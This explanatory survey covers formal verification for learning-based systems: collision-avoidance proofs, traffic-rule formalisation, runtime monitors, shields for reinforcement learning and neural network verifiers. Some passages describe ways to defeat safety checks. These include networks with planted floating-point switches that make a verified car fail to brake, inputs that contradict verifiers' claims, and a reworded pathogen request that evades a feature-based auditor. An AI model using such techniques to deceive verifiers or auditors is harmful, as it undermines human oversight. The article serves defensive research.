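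The proof also assumes that the intruder keeps a constant velocity and that the pilot complies, but neither is certain. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen in Germany, the crews had received conflicting instructions from the older collision-avoidance system and from air traffic control. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) drops the constant-velocity assumption and models the intruder as a second player in a game. It proves that under certain conditions the pilot has a winning strategy, meaning some manoeuvre that avoids a near collision whatever the intruder does. This proof still has to limit the intruder's vertical acceleration, because a pilot cannot be sure of escaping a more agile aircraft.

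According to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), the original ACAS X proof required hundreds of hours of human interaction. The paper's own method automatically derives an explicit safe region from a trajectory. Transferring the safety proof from the slow condition to the fast one took over 200 proof commands until Prebet and Platzer introduced a method in 2026 that needs 16. Proofs about neural networks, such as those for the related system ACAS Xu, use other techniques.

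### Rules of the road

A car that shares the road with other drivers cannot avoid every collision by itself. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a proposal from Intel's subsidiary Mobileye, sets out rules that would prevent all accidents if every car followed them. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS breaks safety down into concrete conditions that engineers can check, without prescribing how to drive. It aims to prove mathematically that cars meeting these conditions do not collide.

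For a car following another in the same lane, the RSS distance is the braking formula above, with the car's response time in place of e, minus the shortest distance in which the front car could stop. If both cars travel at 10 m/s and the front car can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 100/16 = 6.25 m to stop. The car behind must then keep at least 11.414 − 6.25 = 5.164 m away. This result depends on the front driver braking no harder than 8 m/s², so 5.164 m is far too little if the front car hits a lorry and stops immediately.

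Each traffic situation needs its own rule and its own proof. Hasuo and colleagues developed a logic called dFHL for writing these proofs. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes its basic statement, which has four parts:

[P] α [Q] : S

If the condition P holds when the manoeuvre α begins, then α finishes, the goal Q holds at the end, and the safety condition S holds throughout. Including Q allows a proof of progress as well as safety. For example, one proved rule covers a car that has to pull over and stop at a chosen place on the roadside. A car that stayed in its lane and braked would satisfy S but not Q.

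Long manoeuvres can be proved in pieces. If one manoeuvre leads from condition A to condition B, and a second leads from B to C, then doing them in sequence leads from A to C. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies this approach to intersections. Each scenario still needs its own proof, so no theorem covers a car in a situation that nobody has analysed.

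RSS also contains social judgements, since it permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving. The original proposal gives the equations of motion but does not state the rules in a formal logic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) translates the rules into deontic logic so that people can derive what they imply.

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff expressed some of the highway rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic as formulas in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They aimed to settle liability, reasoning that a vehicle that provably obeys the rules at all times cannot be to blame for a collision. That conclusion depends on a court accepting that the formulas mean the same as the law.

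Vague legal terms such as "safe distance" make it difficult to prove that an autonomous vehicle obeys traffic rules. In 2017, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, who included legal scholars from the University of Würzburg, dealt with such terms in two stages in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*. They first wrote each rule with its vague terms left as single symbols, then defined each symbol precisely. The theorem prover Isabelle can turn the result into a program that checks recorded driving for violations. For safe distance, the group proved that its checker is sound and complete, meaning that it accepts all safe distances and no others.

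*Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* lists later formalisations of German interstate rules and of parts of California's driver's manual. It argues that such work often lacks evidence that the formal rules help real driving systems.

### From a proof to a runtime monitor

Runtime monitors can detect when a car departs from the model used in its proof. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives such monitors from the model. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes how the monitors check whether some run of the model could lead from the previous measurements to the current ones. ModelPlex simplifies this check to a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly, and it proves that the simplification is correct.

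A controller monitor checks decisions. For the braking example, it accepts a proposed acceleration a if

a = −b, or a = A and m − x ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev).

A monitor sits between the controller and the car's brakes and accelerator. If it rejects one of the controller's decisions, the car brakes instead, which the proof shows is safe.

A model monitor checks whether the car's actual motion matches the model's predictions. Suppose the car starts braking at 10.2 m/s on the wet road from the earlier example. After 0.1 s the model predicts a speed of 9.7 m/s, but the car is still travelling at 9.9 m/s. The monitor detects the difference within one interval, but by then the car has 9.4 m left and needs 16.3 m to stop. Although a monitor can discard a bad decision before it takes effect, it cannot undo motion. Even so, early warning lets the car slow down, sound its horn or steer away.

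Engineers can also write monitors by hand. Farrell and colleagues describe a case study of a simulated warehouse in which a monitor checks the distance between a gantry robot and a human operator, using limits based on robot safety standards. A derived monitor has the advantage that its condition comes from the model used in the safety proof, so the theorem applies whenever the condition is met.

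### Restricting a learning controller

The braking proof holds whichever permitted action the car takes, so a learning program can make that choice. This matters for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards, because the program has to make mistakes to learn.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced the term "shield" for a component that keeps a learning agent from violating a specification. The shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Either way, it should interfere only when safety requires it.

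Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used ModelPlex monitors to keep a learning agent safe. As long as the model monitor finds that the world matches the model, the agent may explore any action that the controller monitor accepts. They proved that the model's safety guarantee then carries over to the agent, during training and afterwards. If the world departs from the model, the agent stops pursuing efficiency and tries to learn how to return to situations the model covers. In tests on a simple model of adaptive cruise control, the agent kept the performance benefits of learning.

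Once the model fails to match the system's real behavior, the proof no longer guarantees the agent's safety, and the agent can only make informed guesses about how to return to conditions the model describes. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this by changing the differential equations, the control program and the safety proof together, so that an altered model has its own proof.

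Designers can also avoid failures by making the model very cautious, but this limits performance. A train that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s on level track. If an unknown slope might reduce its braking by 1 m/s², it must allow 12.5 m everywhere. Feng, Zhu and colleagues developed shields that relax as the agent learns about its surroundings (*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, 2025). The proof covers every slope within stated bounds, and the train tightens those bounds by measuring its acceleration. As the train moves away from a measured point, the bounds loosen again, at a rate that depends on how sharply the track's slope can change.

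Because the measurements are noisy, each tighter bound has a small chance of being wrong. The designer sets a limit on the total risk, for example one in ten million for each training episode. Feng and colleagues proved that the agent's probability of being unsafe stays within that limit. The agent chooses which measurements to combine without seeing their values, since otherwise it could pick the ones that happened to allow faster driving.

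They tested the method in simulation. The table gives average results, with higher rewards for better performance. The shielded agents never crashed.

| Task | Crashes in training, no shield | Crashes after training, no shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 110.7 | 1.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied, irregular tracks | 102.7 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
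| Robot finding a bridge at night | 325.7 | 0.7 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987.0 | 25.0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The adaptive shield recovered much of the performance lost under a fixed shield. In the bridge task, the robot under a fixed shield could not learn to cross because it could never use what its lamp revealed. The theorem requires the surroundings to fit the shield's assumptions, and the simulated surroundings did, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the software implements the theorem. The experiments do not test how often a real railway or airspace would break those assumptions.

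The four tasks produced 32 statements to prove. KeYmaera X could prove 27 of them automatically or with trivial help, and an experienced user could prove each of the other five in under an hour. Shielding increased training time by at most 15%.

All these monitors need the machine's position and speed as numbers. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that Fulton and Platzer's method works on such a symbolic description of the world. A car that uses a camera must first turn images into distances, usually with a neural network, and the monitor is only as reliable as those distances.

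## How are properties of a neural network proved?

When a car's monitor gets its distances from a neural network, the car's safety depends on that network, so researchers also try to prove properties of networks directly. A trained network is a fixed mathematical function that passes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or sensor readings, through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and usually applies a simple non-linear function to the result. Training sets the weights, and people usually cannot say what any one of them is for. A proof therefore has to work from the arithmetic, because there is no programmer's reasoning to follow.

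Let N be the network, X a region of possible inputs and Q a condition on the output. The specification is:

∀x (x ∈ X → Q(N(x)))

For local robustness, X contains every input within distance δ of a given input, and Q requires the network to give the same answer for all of them. Like SMT solvers, most tools search for a counterexample, which here is an input in X whose output violates Q. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once.

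### Why each ReLU splits the problem

The most studied non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU is active when its input z is positive, and it passes z on unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. It is linear in either state, so if the state of every ReLU is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and standard methods can quickly find its largest and smallest values. But n ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs.

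A network with two ReLUs is small enough to work through by hand:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the task is to prove that y is at most 1.5. Bound propagation starts with the limits on the inputs and works out limits for each layer in turn. The simplest version uses intervals. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2.

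The bound of 2 is too weak to prove the property, but it does not refute it either. It is the sum of the two ReLUs' largest values, which no single input produces together. The first ReLU reaches 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and the second only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1.

Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ solves the problem:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second ReLU outputs 0, and y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.
- If x₁ ≤ x₂, the first ReLU outputs 0, and y = x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1.

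Branch-and-bound repeats these steps on a larger scale. The tool computes bounds for the whole region. If they are too weak, it splits the region in two and tries each part, continuing until it has proved the property in every part or found a counterexample. In principle this always ends for a ReLU network, because enough splits fix the state of every unit.

A tool can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Cutting each input's range in half divides the square of possible inputs into four quarters, and interval bounds then give y ≤ 1 in each. This works well when there are few inputs. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) found that splitting the inputs performed clearly better than splitting ReLUs on networks with four and five inputs. An image has thousands of inputs, and halving every range would create far too many parts, so tools for image networks usually split ReLUs.

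### Tighter bounds

Better bounds mean fewer splits. α,β-CROWN, a verifier from a team led at the University of Illinois, replaces intervals with straight lines. When z lies between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the line (z + 1)/2, which joins its two ends. In the example, z = x₁ − x₂, so:

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1

This proves the property without any split. The lines preserve the fact that one ReLU's input is the negative of the other's, which was lost with the intervals.

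α and β stand for numbers that the tool adjusts to improve its bounds. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains what each adds to the original CROWN method. Another small network illustrates both. Its output is ReLU(z) − z/2, with z again between −1 and 1, and the task is to prove that the output never falls below −0.1.

Each α value is the slope of a line αz that lies below a ReLU, and it can be anything from 0 to 1. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives the lower bound αz − z/2. With a slope of ½ the bound is always 0 and the proof succeeds, but with a slope of 0 or 1 it can be as low as −0.5 and the proof fails. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step much as training adjusts a network. A poor search makes the bound weaker but never unsound, because every slope from 0 to 1 is valid.

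The β values let the tool use the constraint that a split adds. Suppose it splits on the sign of z. In the case z ≥ 0 the output is z/2, but minimising z/2 over all the original inputs still gives −0.5. The tool can instead minimise z/2 − βz over those inputs, for any β ≥ 0. Since z ≥ 0 in this case, z/2 − βz is never more than z/2, so its minimum is still a valid lower bound. With β = ½ the minimum is 0. The tool can therefore account for a split without solving a separate optimisation problem exactly for each branch. A graphics processor can compute such bounds for many branches at once, and MathWorks' settings for one test case use batches of 1,000.

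Some properties can still be proved only by splitting the problem into cases. For example, the largest value of ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − ½) is 0.5, but the best upper bound from straight lines is 0.75. Splitting once on the sign of z makes the bound exact. MathWorks notes that CROWN and α-CROWN are incomplete on their own, whereas β-CROWN with branch-and-bound is complete for ReLU networks.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, organises the search as an SMT solver does. It treats "this unit is active" as a yes-or-no variable and guesses values one at a time, using bounds after each guess to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If not, it works out which guesses ruled one out and records a rule against combining them. For example, it may learn that units 12 and 40 cannot both be active in any counterexample. That rule excludes a quarter of all combinations and applies in every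 branch of the search. According to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, NeuralSAT needs no tuning for each problem, unlike many other verifiers.

### Reluplex and the difficulty of the problem

Before 2017, dedicated tools could handle only very small networks, for example with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented an SMT solver that could verify networks with 300 units. The solver extends the simplex method, which solves linear inequalities by starting from trial values and repeatedly correcting those that break a constraint. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't match the function. It then corrects the mismatches one at a time, and splits on a ReLU only after five corrections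 have failed to fix it. Splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the states of all the rest.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers and the optimisation program Gurobi on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. None of the other programs answered more than three. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each.

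They also gave a proof that the problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but a method that quickly decided whether one exists, for every network, would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other hard problems. The proof turns one of those problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

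1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results, and the formula is satisfiable if the total can equal the number of clauses.

This works only if every input is 0 or 1, but a network also accepts the values in between. Katz and colleagues added a check that was supposed to keep each input close to 0 or 1. However, an input of ½ passes the check, and if every input is ½, every clause evaluates to 1, so every formula would seem satisfiable. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) identified and repaired flaws in this part of the proof and in the claim that counterexamples are quick to check, which did not account for how many digits an input might need. One check that works, which has the same form as the first example above, requires ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) to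 equal ½. For x between 0 and 1, this is true only when x is 0 or 1.

The result therefore stands. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. These results concern the worst case, but the networks people want to verify are often much easier.

### ACAS Xu

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It advises the aircraft to continue ("clear of conflict") or to turn left or right, weakly or strongly. It chooses this advice using a table of scores that takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Its developers therefore trained 45 small networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the five possible previous pieces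 of advice and nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing cannot cover every value of inputs that vary continuously.

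Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties. Two of them show how much the tools have improved:

- **Property 6:** if the intruder is at least 12,000 feet away, well to one side or behind, and flying in almost the opposite direction, the network advises "clear of conflict".
- **Property 7:** if the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for 100 seconds, the network never advises a strong turn.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | 2026 |
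|---|---|---|
| 6 | Proved in about 50 hours | Proved in 8.4 seconds |
| 7 | No answer before the time limit | Counterexample in 0.37 seconds |

The 2026 times come from Ladner and colleagues and exclude start-up time. The tool Vibecheck proved property 6, and α,β-CROWN found the counterexample to property 7. Progress was gradual, and in tests for *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), most methods still failed on the hardest ACAS Xu cases after two hours on one processor core. Better hardware explains part of the improvement but probably not most of it, since another tool, nnenum, proved property 6 in 36.4 seconds in 2026 without a graphics processor.

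Property 7 turned out to be false, so a single counterexample would have settled the question Reluplex was running on. Modern verifiers often start with, or add, a direct search for counterexamples that follows the network's gradient towards outputs closer to violating the property. This can find a violation long before a systematic search would.

A counterexample can reveal a fault in the specification rather than in the network. Property 2, which says that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower, was too strict. Reluplex found violations in 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues reported that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour their previous advice. Property 8 also failed, but in that case the network's output differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce, so its developers planned to retrain it.

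Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness around five arbitrary inputs. At one input, they proved that the advice stayed the same within a distance of 0.025 but found a counterexample within 0.05. Larger regions took much longer to check, and at another input the time rose from 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01 to about four hours for 0.1. They also defined global robustness, which compares two copies of the network on every pair of nearby inputs. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region, and in 2017 they could prove it only for small networks.

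### Networks that steer a system over time

None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will miss each other. Each concerns one piece of advice, while a collision depends on a whole series of them and on how the aircraft move in between. In a closed loop, the network's output changes the physical state, which becomes the network's next input. If f describes the physics, the state evolves as:

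xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, N(xₜ))

The specification requires the system to stay safe up to some time limit from every starting state in a given region. A tool can compute a set that contains all possible states after one step, use that set as the input region for the next step, and repeat this until the time limit. Each set is usually a little too large, and these errors can build up from step to step.

Suppose a robot starts between 10 and 12 metres from a wall. At each step, a network with one ReLU moves it ½ReLU(d − 2) metres forward, where d is its current distance from the wall in metres. The table compares its true distance with the interval bounds.

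| Step | True distance (m) | Interval bounds (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| 1 | 6 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
| 2 | 4 to 4.5 | 2 to 6.5 |
| 3 | 3 to 3.25 | −0.25 to 6.5 |

After three steps, the interval bounds cannot rule out a collision, although the robot never comes within 2 metres of the wall. The bounds combine the shortest distance with the longest move, but the robot makes its longest move only when it starts farthest away.

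*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) describes the tool CORA, which analyses such loops, for example to check that a network-controlled car keeps a safe distance for a certain time. CORA represents sets of states as zonotopes, in which different quantities can share the same uncertainty. The robot's starting distance becomes 11 + e, where e lies between −1 and 1. Its move is then 4.5 + 0.5e, and its new distance is 6.5 + 0.5e, which gives the true range of 6 to 7 metres. This range is exact because the ReLU stays active and the motion is linear. In more complicated systems, every approximation adds a new uncertain term, so the sets still tend to grow.

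### Neural certificates

Step-by-step analysis covers only a limited time. A proof for all time needs an invariant, like the braking-distance condition used to prove a car safe however often its controller ran. For the robot, d ≥ 2 is an invariant because whenever it holds, the next distance is d/2 + 1, which is also at least 2.

For more complex systems, people may not be able to find an invariant by hand. They can train a second network, V, to supply one. The invariant is V(x) ≤ 0. As with the car, it must hold at the start, guarantee safety and survive every step. The last condition now involves both networks:

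If V(x) ≤ 0, then V(f(x, N(x))) ≤ 0.

The robot could use V(d) = 2 − d. Each step halves V, so if V starts at or below 0, it stays there.

Each condition must again hold for every input in a region, so the same verifiers can check it once engineers combine the controller, the physics and the certificate into a single network. Engineers do not have to trust V beforehand, because the proof fails if training produces a bad certificate, and the counterexample can help to retrain it.

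Ladner and colleagues include a set of such problems, called cersyve, based on control tasks with two to six state variables. Verifiers proved six of its 12 certificates and found counterexamples to the other six. Unlike local robustness properties, the conditions in these problems must hold throughout a bounded space of states, not just near selected examples.

A Lyapunov function, a related kind of certificate, is a quantity, similar to energy, that falls at every step. It can show that a system both stays safe and settles down. In one set of problems, a network steers a simulated quadrotor drone in two dimensions. The flight equations contain curves that many verifiers handle poorly, so the designers trained another small ReLU network to approximate them, and the proofs apply to that approximation. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new way of discarding parts of the search space cut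 α,β-CROWN's running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

### Proofs that another program can check

Users can check a counterexample that a verifier reports, but when it reports that a property holds, it usually provides no evidence they can check. That result depends on a large program and millions of rounded calculations. Reluplex measured its rounding error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and reset its table of equations if the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues stated that this did not guarantee soundness. They suggested in 2017 that future versions could produce proofs for other programs to check.

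Later results support the idea. In the 2026 competition, eight of 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One tool, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after only sampling and optimising the network's outputs, which its developer acknowledges is unsound. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool. It made no known errors in the competition, but perhaps nobody has read its code closely, so users have little reason to trust it.

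A checkable proof records the splits and a reason why each branch contains no counterexample. For the first example in this section, the proof that y ≤ 1.5 could be:

1. In every case, x₁ ≥ x₂ or x₂ ≥ x₁.
2. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then y = x₁ − x₂. Adding x₁ ≤ 1 and −x₂ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.
3. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y = x₂ − x₁. Adding x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ ≤ 0 gives y ≤ 1.

The same format works for larger networks. Farkas' lemma guarantees that if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them produces an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1. The verifier can find the weights by any method. A much smaller program then checks that the splits cover every case and adds up the weighted inequalities with exact fractions. Users have to trust only that program, as they trust the small core of a proof assistant.

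The main drawback is the size of the proof. Reluplex made 548,496 splits to prove property 6, so a proof that recorded them all would have more than half a million branches. Better bounds shorten both the search and the proof, but NP-completeness gives good reason to think that some true properties have no short proof.

Ladner and colleagues cite a growing body of research on the problem. Isac and colleagues published a method for neural network verifiers to produce proofs in 2022. Elboher and colleagues published one in 2025 for verifiers that work on a simplified version of the network, where the proof must also justify the simplification. In 2026, NeuralSAT's developers published work on generating and checking proofs. The competition's organisers have a longer-term goal of requiring a proof for every claim that a property holds.

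## What do proofs about learning-based systems leave out?

A proof covers only the property, inputs and network specified in it, even if an independent program has checked the proof. Car makers would like to prove that a car's camera network detects pedestrians, but nobody can do that yet. Verifiers prove narrower statements, whose value depends on how close they come to what the car maker wanted to prove.

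### Properties that stand in for meaning

The natural specification for a neural network that processes camera images is "if the image contains a pedestrian, report a pedestrian". The required output is easy to specify, but "the image contains a pedestrian" would have to be written as a formula over pixel values. Nobody knows how to write that formula, which is why engineers train a network. Charisi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with ethical terms, which engineers can implement only in a reduced form with a single clear interpretation.

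Verifiers therefore often check local robustness, meaning that small changes to an image don't change the network's output, which needs no definition of a pedestrian. However, a robust network can still be wrong. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust. More realistically, a network might label a person in a dark coat as a shadow. If it scores "shadow" well above the other labels, a verifier can prove that every similar image also gets that label, and a wider margin tends to make the proof easier.

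One remedy is to measure certified accuracy, the share of human-labelled test images that the network labels correctly and for which a verifier also proves it robust. Ladner and colleagues report this measure for networks trained to be robust, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Largest change to each pixel value | Correct labels | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|
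| 2 of 255 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 of 255 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Both rows use the same network design, so the large drop in accuracy comes from the stronger guarantee. The labels apply only to the test images.

Another approach defines the inputs by what they represent. One set of problems that Ladner and colleagues describe joins two networks. The first generates a camera image of a vehicle from a requested distance and four other numbers that vary the scene. The second estimates the distance from the image. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the requested distance for every combination of the five numbers within small ranges, so it is stated in terms of distance rather than pixels. But it covers only images that the first network can generate. If that network shows the vehicle at 20 metres when the requested distance is 10, and the second network estimates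 10, the proof can still succeed even though the estimate is wrong.

Researchers also try to interpret what a language model is processing by training a replacement network whose units, called features, each respond to a recognisable topic. A safety rule could then refer to a feature such as "cultivating a pathogen". Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, found these interpretations fragile. In their example, a small change to the wording of a request replaced the dominant features about pathogens with features about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on the features would have let the request through.

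Ladner and Althoff then adapted neural network verifiers to bound the largest difference between a replacement network and the part of the model it replaces, one layer at a time. For one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, special training reduced the proved bound by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that the feature remained when synonyms replaced words in the sentence. This is partly due to GPT-2 itself, whose prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) changed for 21% of the sentences in which they replaced a single word with a synonym.

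### Inputs between and beyond the samples

A robustness proof covers a small box around one image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a box that lets each number change by up to 1/255 of its range in either direction fills about 10⁻⁶⁴⁶⁸ of the space of possible images. That figure exaggerates the problem because almost all of the space is noise that no camera would record, but everyday changes also produce images outside the box. If the camera turns slightly and the picture shifts by one pixel, the values along a sharp black-and-white edge can change by all 255 levels, while the proof covers a change of only one level.

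Engineers can instead describe the camera's movement directly. In MetaRoom, a set of problems about indoor robots, the camera moves and a detailed map of the room determines how the image changes. Each proof covers only a small movement, for example 0.01 mm in either direction or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. Covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 proofs for one room and one viewing angle.

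A proof about a network that classifies text may also fail to cover some of the sentences that users write. Ladner and colleagues describe a small network that recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into numbers, which the small network receives as a point with 30 coordinates. Engineers generate paraphrases of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains their points, and try to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. A paraphrase that they did not generate may lie outside the box, where the proof does not apply. The proof also does not cover the language model.

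The best reply is to prove properties of whole regions of inputs, as verifiers do for the aircraft networks of ACAS Xu and for neural certificates. This works for systems with a few inputs that each have a physical meaning. Global robustness would extend the idea to other networks, and *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) develops a method for verifying it. Global robustness can't require that nearby inputs always get the same answer, because any classifier of continuous inputs that can give two different answers has a boundary where inputs arbitrarily close together are classified differently. A useful definition therefore has to limit how much the network's scores may change between nearby inputs, or make an exception near the boundary. Even then, proving that a network is globally robust doesn't show that its answers are correct.

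### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, so their proofs leave out the rounding done by the computer that runs it. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, although double precision gives the correct answer, 1. The order of operations matters even in double precision. Computed from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary from one run to the next.

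In an ordinary network, these floating-point differences are tiny and matter only when two scores are almost equal, but an attacker can look for such cases. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) developed an efficient search for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's robustness claims about an existing network. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

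Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that behave differently depending on the computer that runs them. A simplified version of the idea uses the sum above as a switch:

d = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴
brake score = s − 100 × (1 − d)

Suppose a car's neural network computes a brake score that depends on an intermediate value d. In exact arithmetic, d is 1 and the score is s. In single precision, rounding makes d 0 and the score s − 100, so the car may never brake. A proof about the network in exact arithmetic would be correct but would not show that the deployed car brakes. Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds hold for exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they hold for the network as deployed. None of the verifiers they tested was practically sound.

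More precise arithmetic in the verifier does not solve this, because the deployed network still rounds. An attacker has to plant the switch and know enough about the target computer, so the attack matters most to people who get a network from a supplier they do not trust. For other networks, the natural precaution is to prove the property with a margin larger than the rounding error.

Rounding can also introduce errors into a verifier's own bounds. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tests for this in networks that read documents one step at a time. If the input region shrinks to a single point, a lower bound on the network's margin should equal the actual margin, apart from rounding, and a sound bound can never exceed it. In the test, 23 of the computed bounds exceeded the actual margin.

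Szász and colleagues mention that fixed-point arithmetic could make practical soundness possible. It stores numbers in steps of a fixed size, so designers can limit the rounding error, and sums come out the same in any order if no number grows too large for its format. Engineers can also verify the low-level code. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) applies proof tools, including Lean, to kernels, the small programs that perform a network's calculations on a graphics processor. The researchers found faulty kernels that passed both conventional tests and verification methods based on reasoning about real numbers or integers.

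### Size

In 2026, verifiers work on networks with more than 100 million parameters (the numbers set during training), but they tend to check only the most modest properties of the largest networks.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 each | The advice follows a rule across whole ranges of five inputs |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel value changes by up to 1/255 of its range |
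| Airbus logistics model | 105.8 million | The plan stays valid if details of the problem change by up to 5% |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | The next token stays the same if the numbers representing the text change by up to 0.002 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same after changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image |

The largest language models with public weights have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Language models are also harder to verify than image classifiers of the same size because they are transformers, whose attention layers multiply uncertain quantities, and simple bounding methods often give ranges that are too wide for products. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x × x lies between 0 and 1, but interval arithmetic that treats the two factors separately gives −1 to 1. The excess width can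 grow from layer to layer. The designers of the two vision transformers deliberately gave them only two or three layers and simplified their normalisation, a step that rescales values between layers.

The results for the larger models are partial. *Veriphi* (2026) verified the logistics model on four of ten sampled problems, in an average of 2.6 seconds each. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified GPT-2's next token for 40% of 50 samples. These certificates cover changes of up to 0.002 in the numbers that represent a word, which is usually far less than the difference between two words, so they do not cover synonyms. They also rely on a safety factor of 2. A factor of 1.5 certified 54% of the samples, but some of those certificates were unsound. With the factor of 2, there were no unsound certificates in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, which is good evidence for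 the factor but not a proof.

*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* reports that, for three kinds of network, the computation required by the CROWN method grew roughly with the square of the document's length, so a document twice as long required about four times as much.

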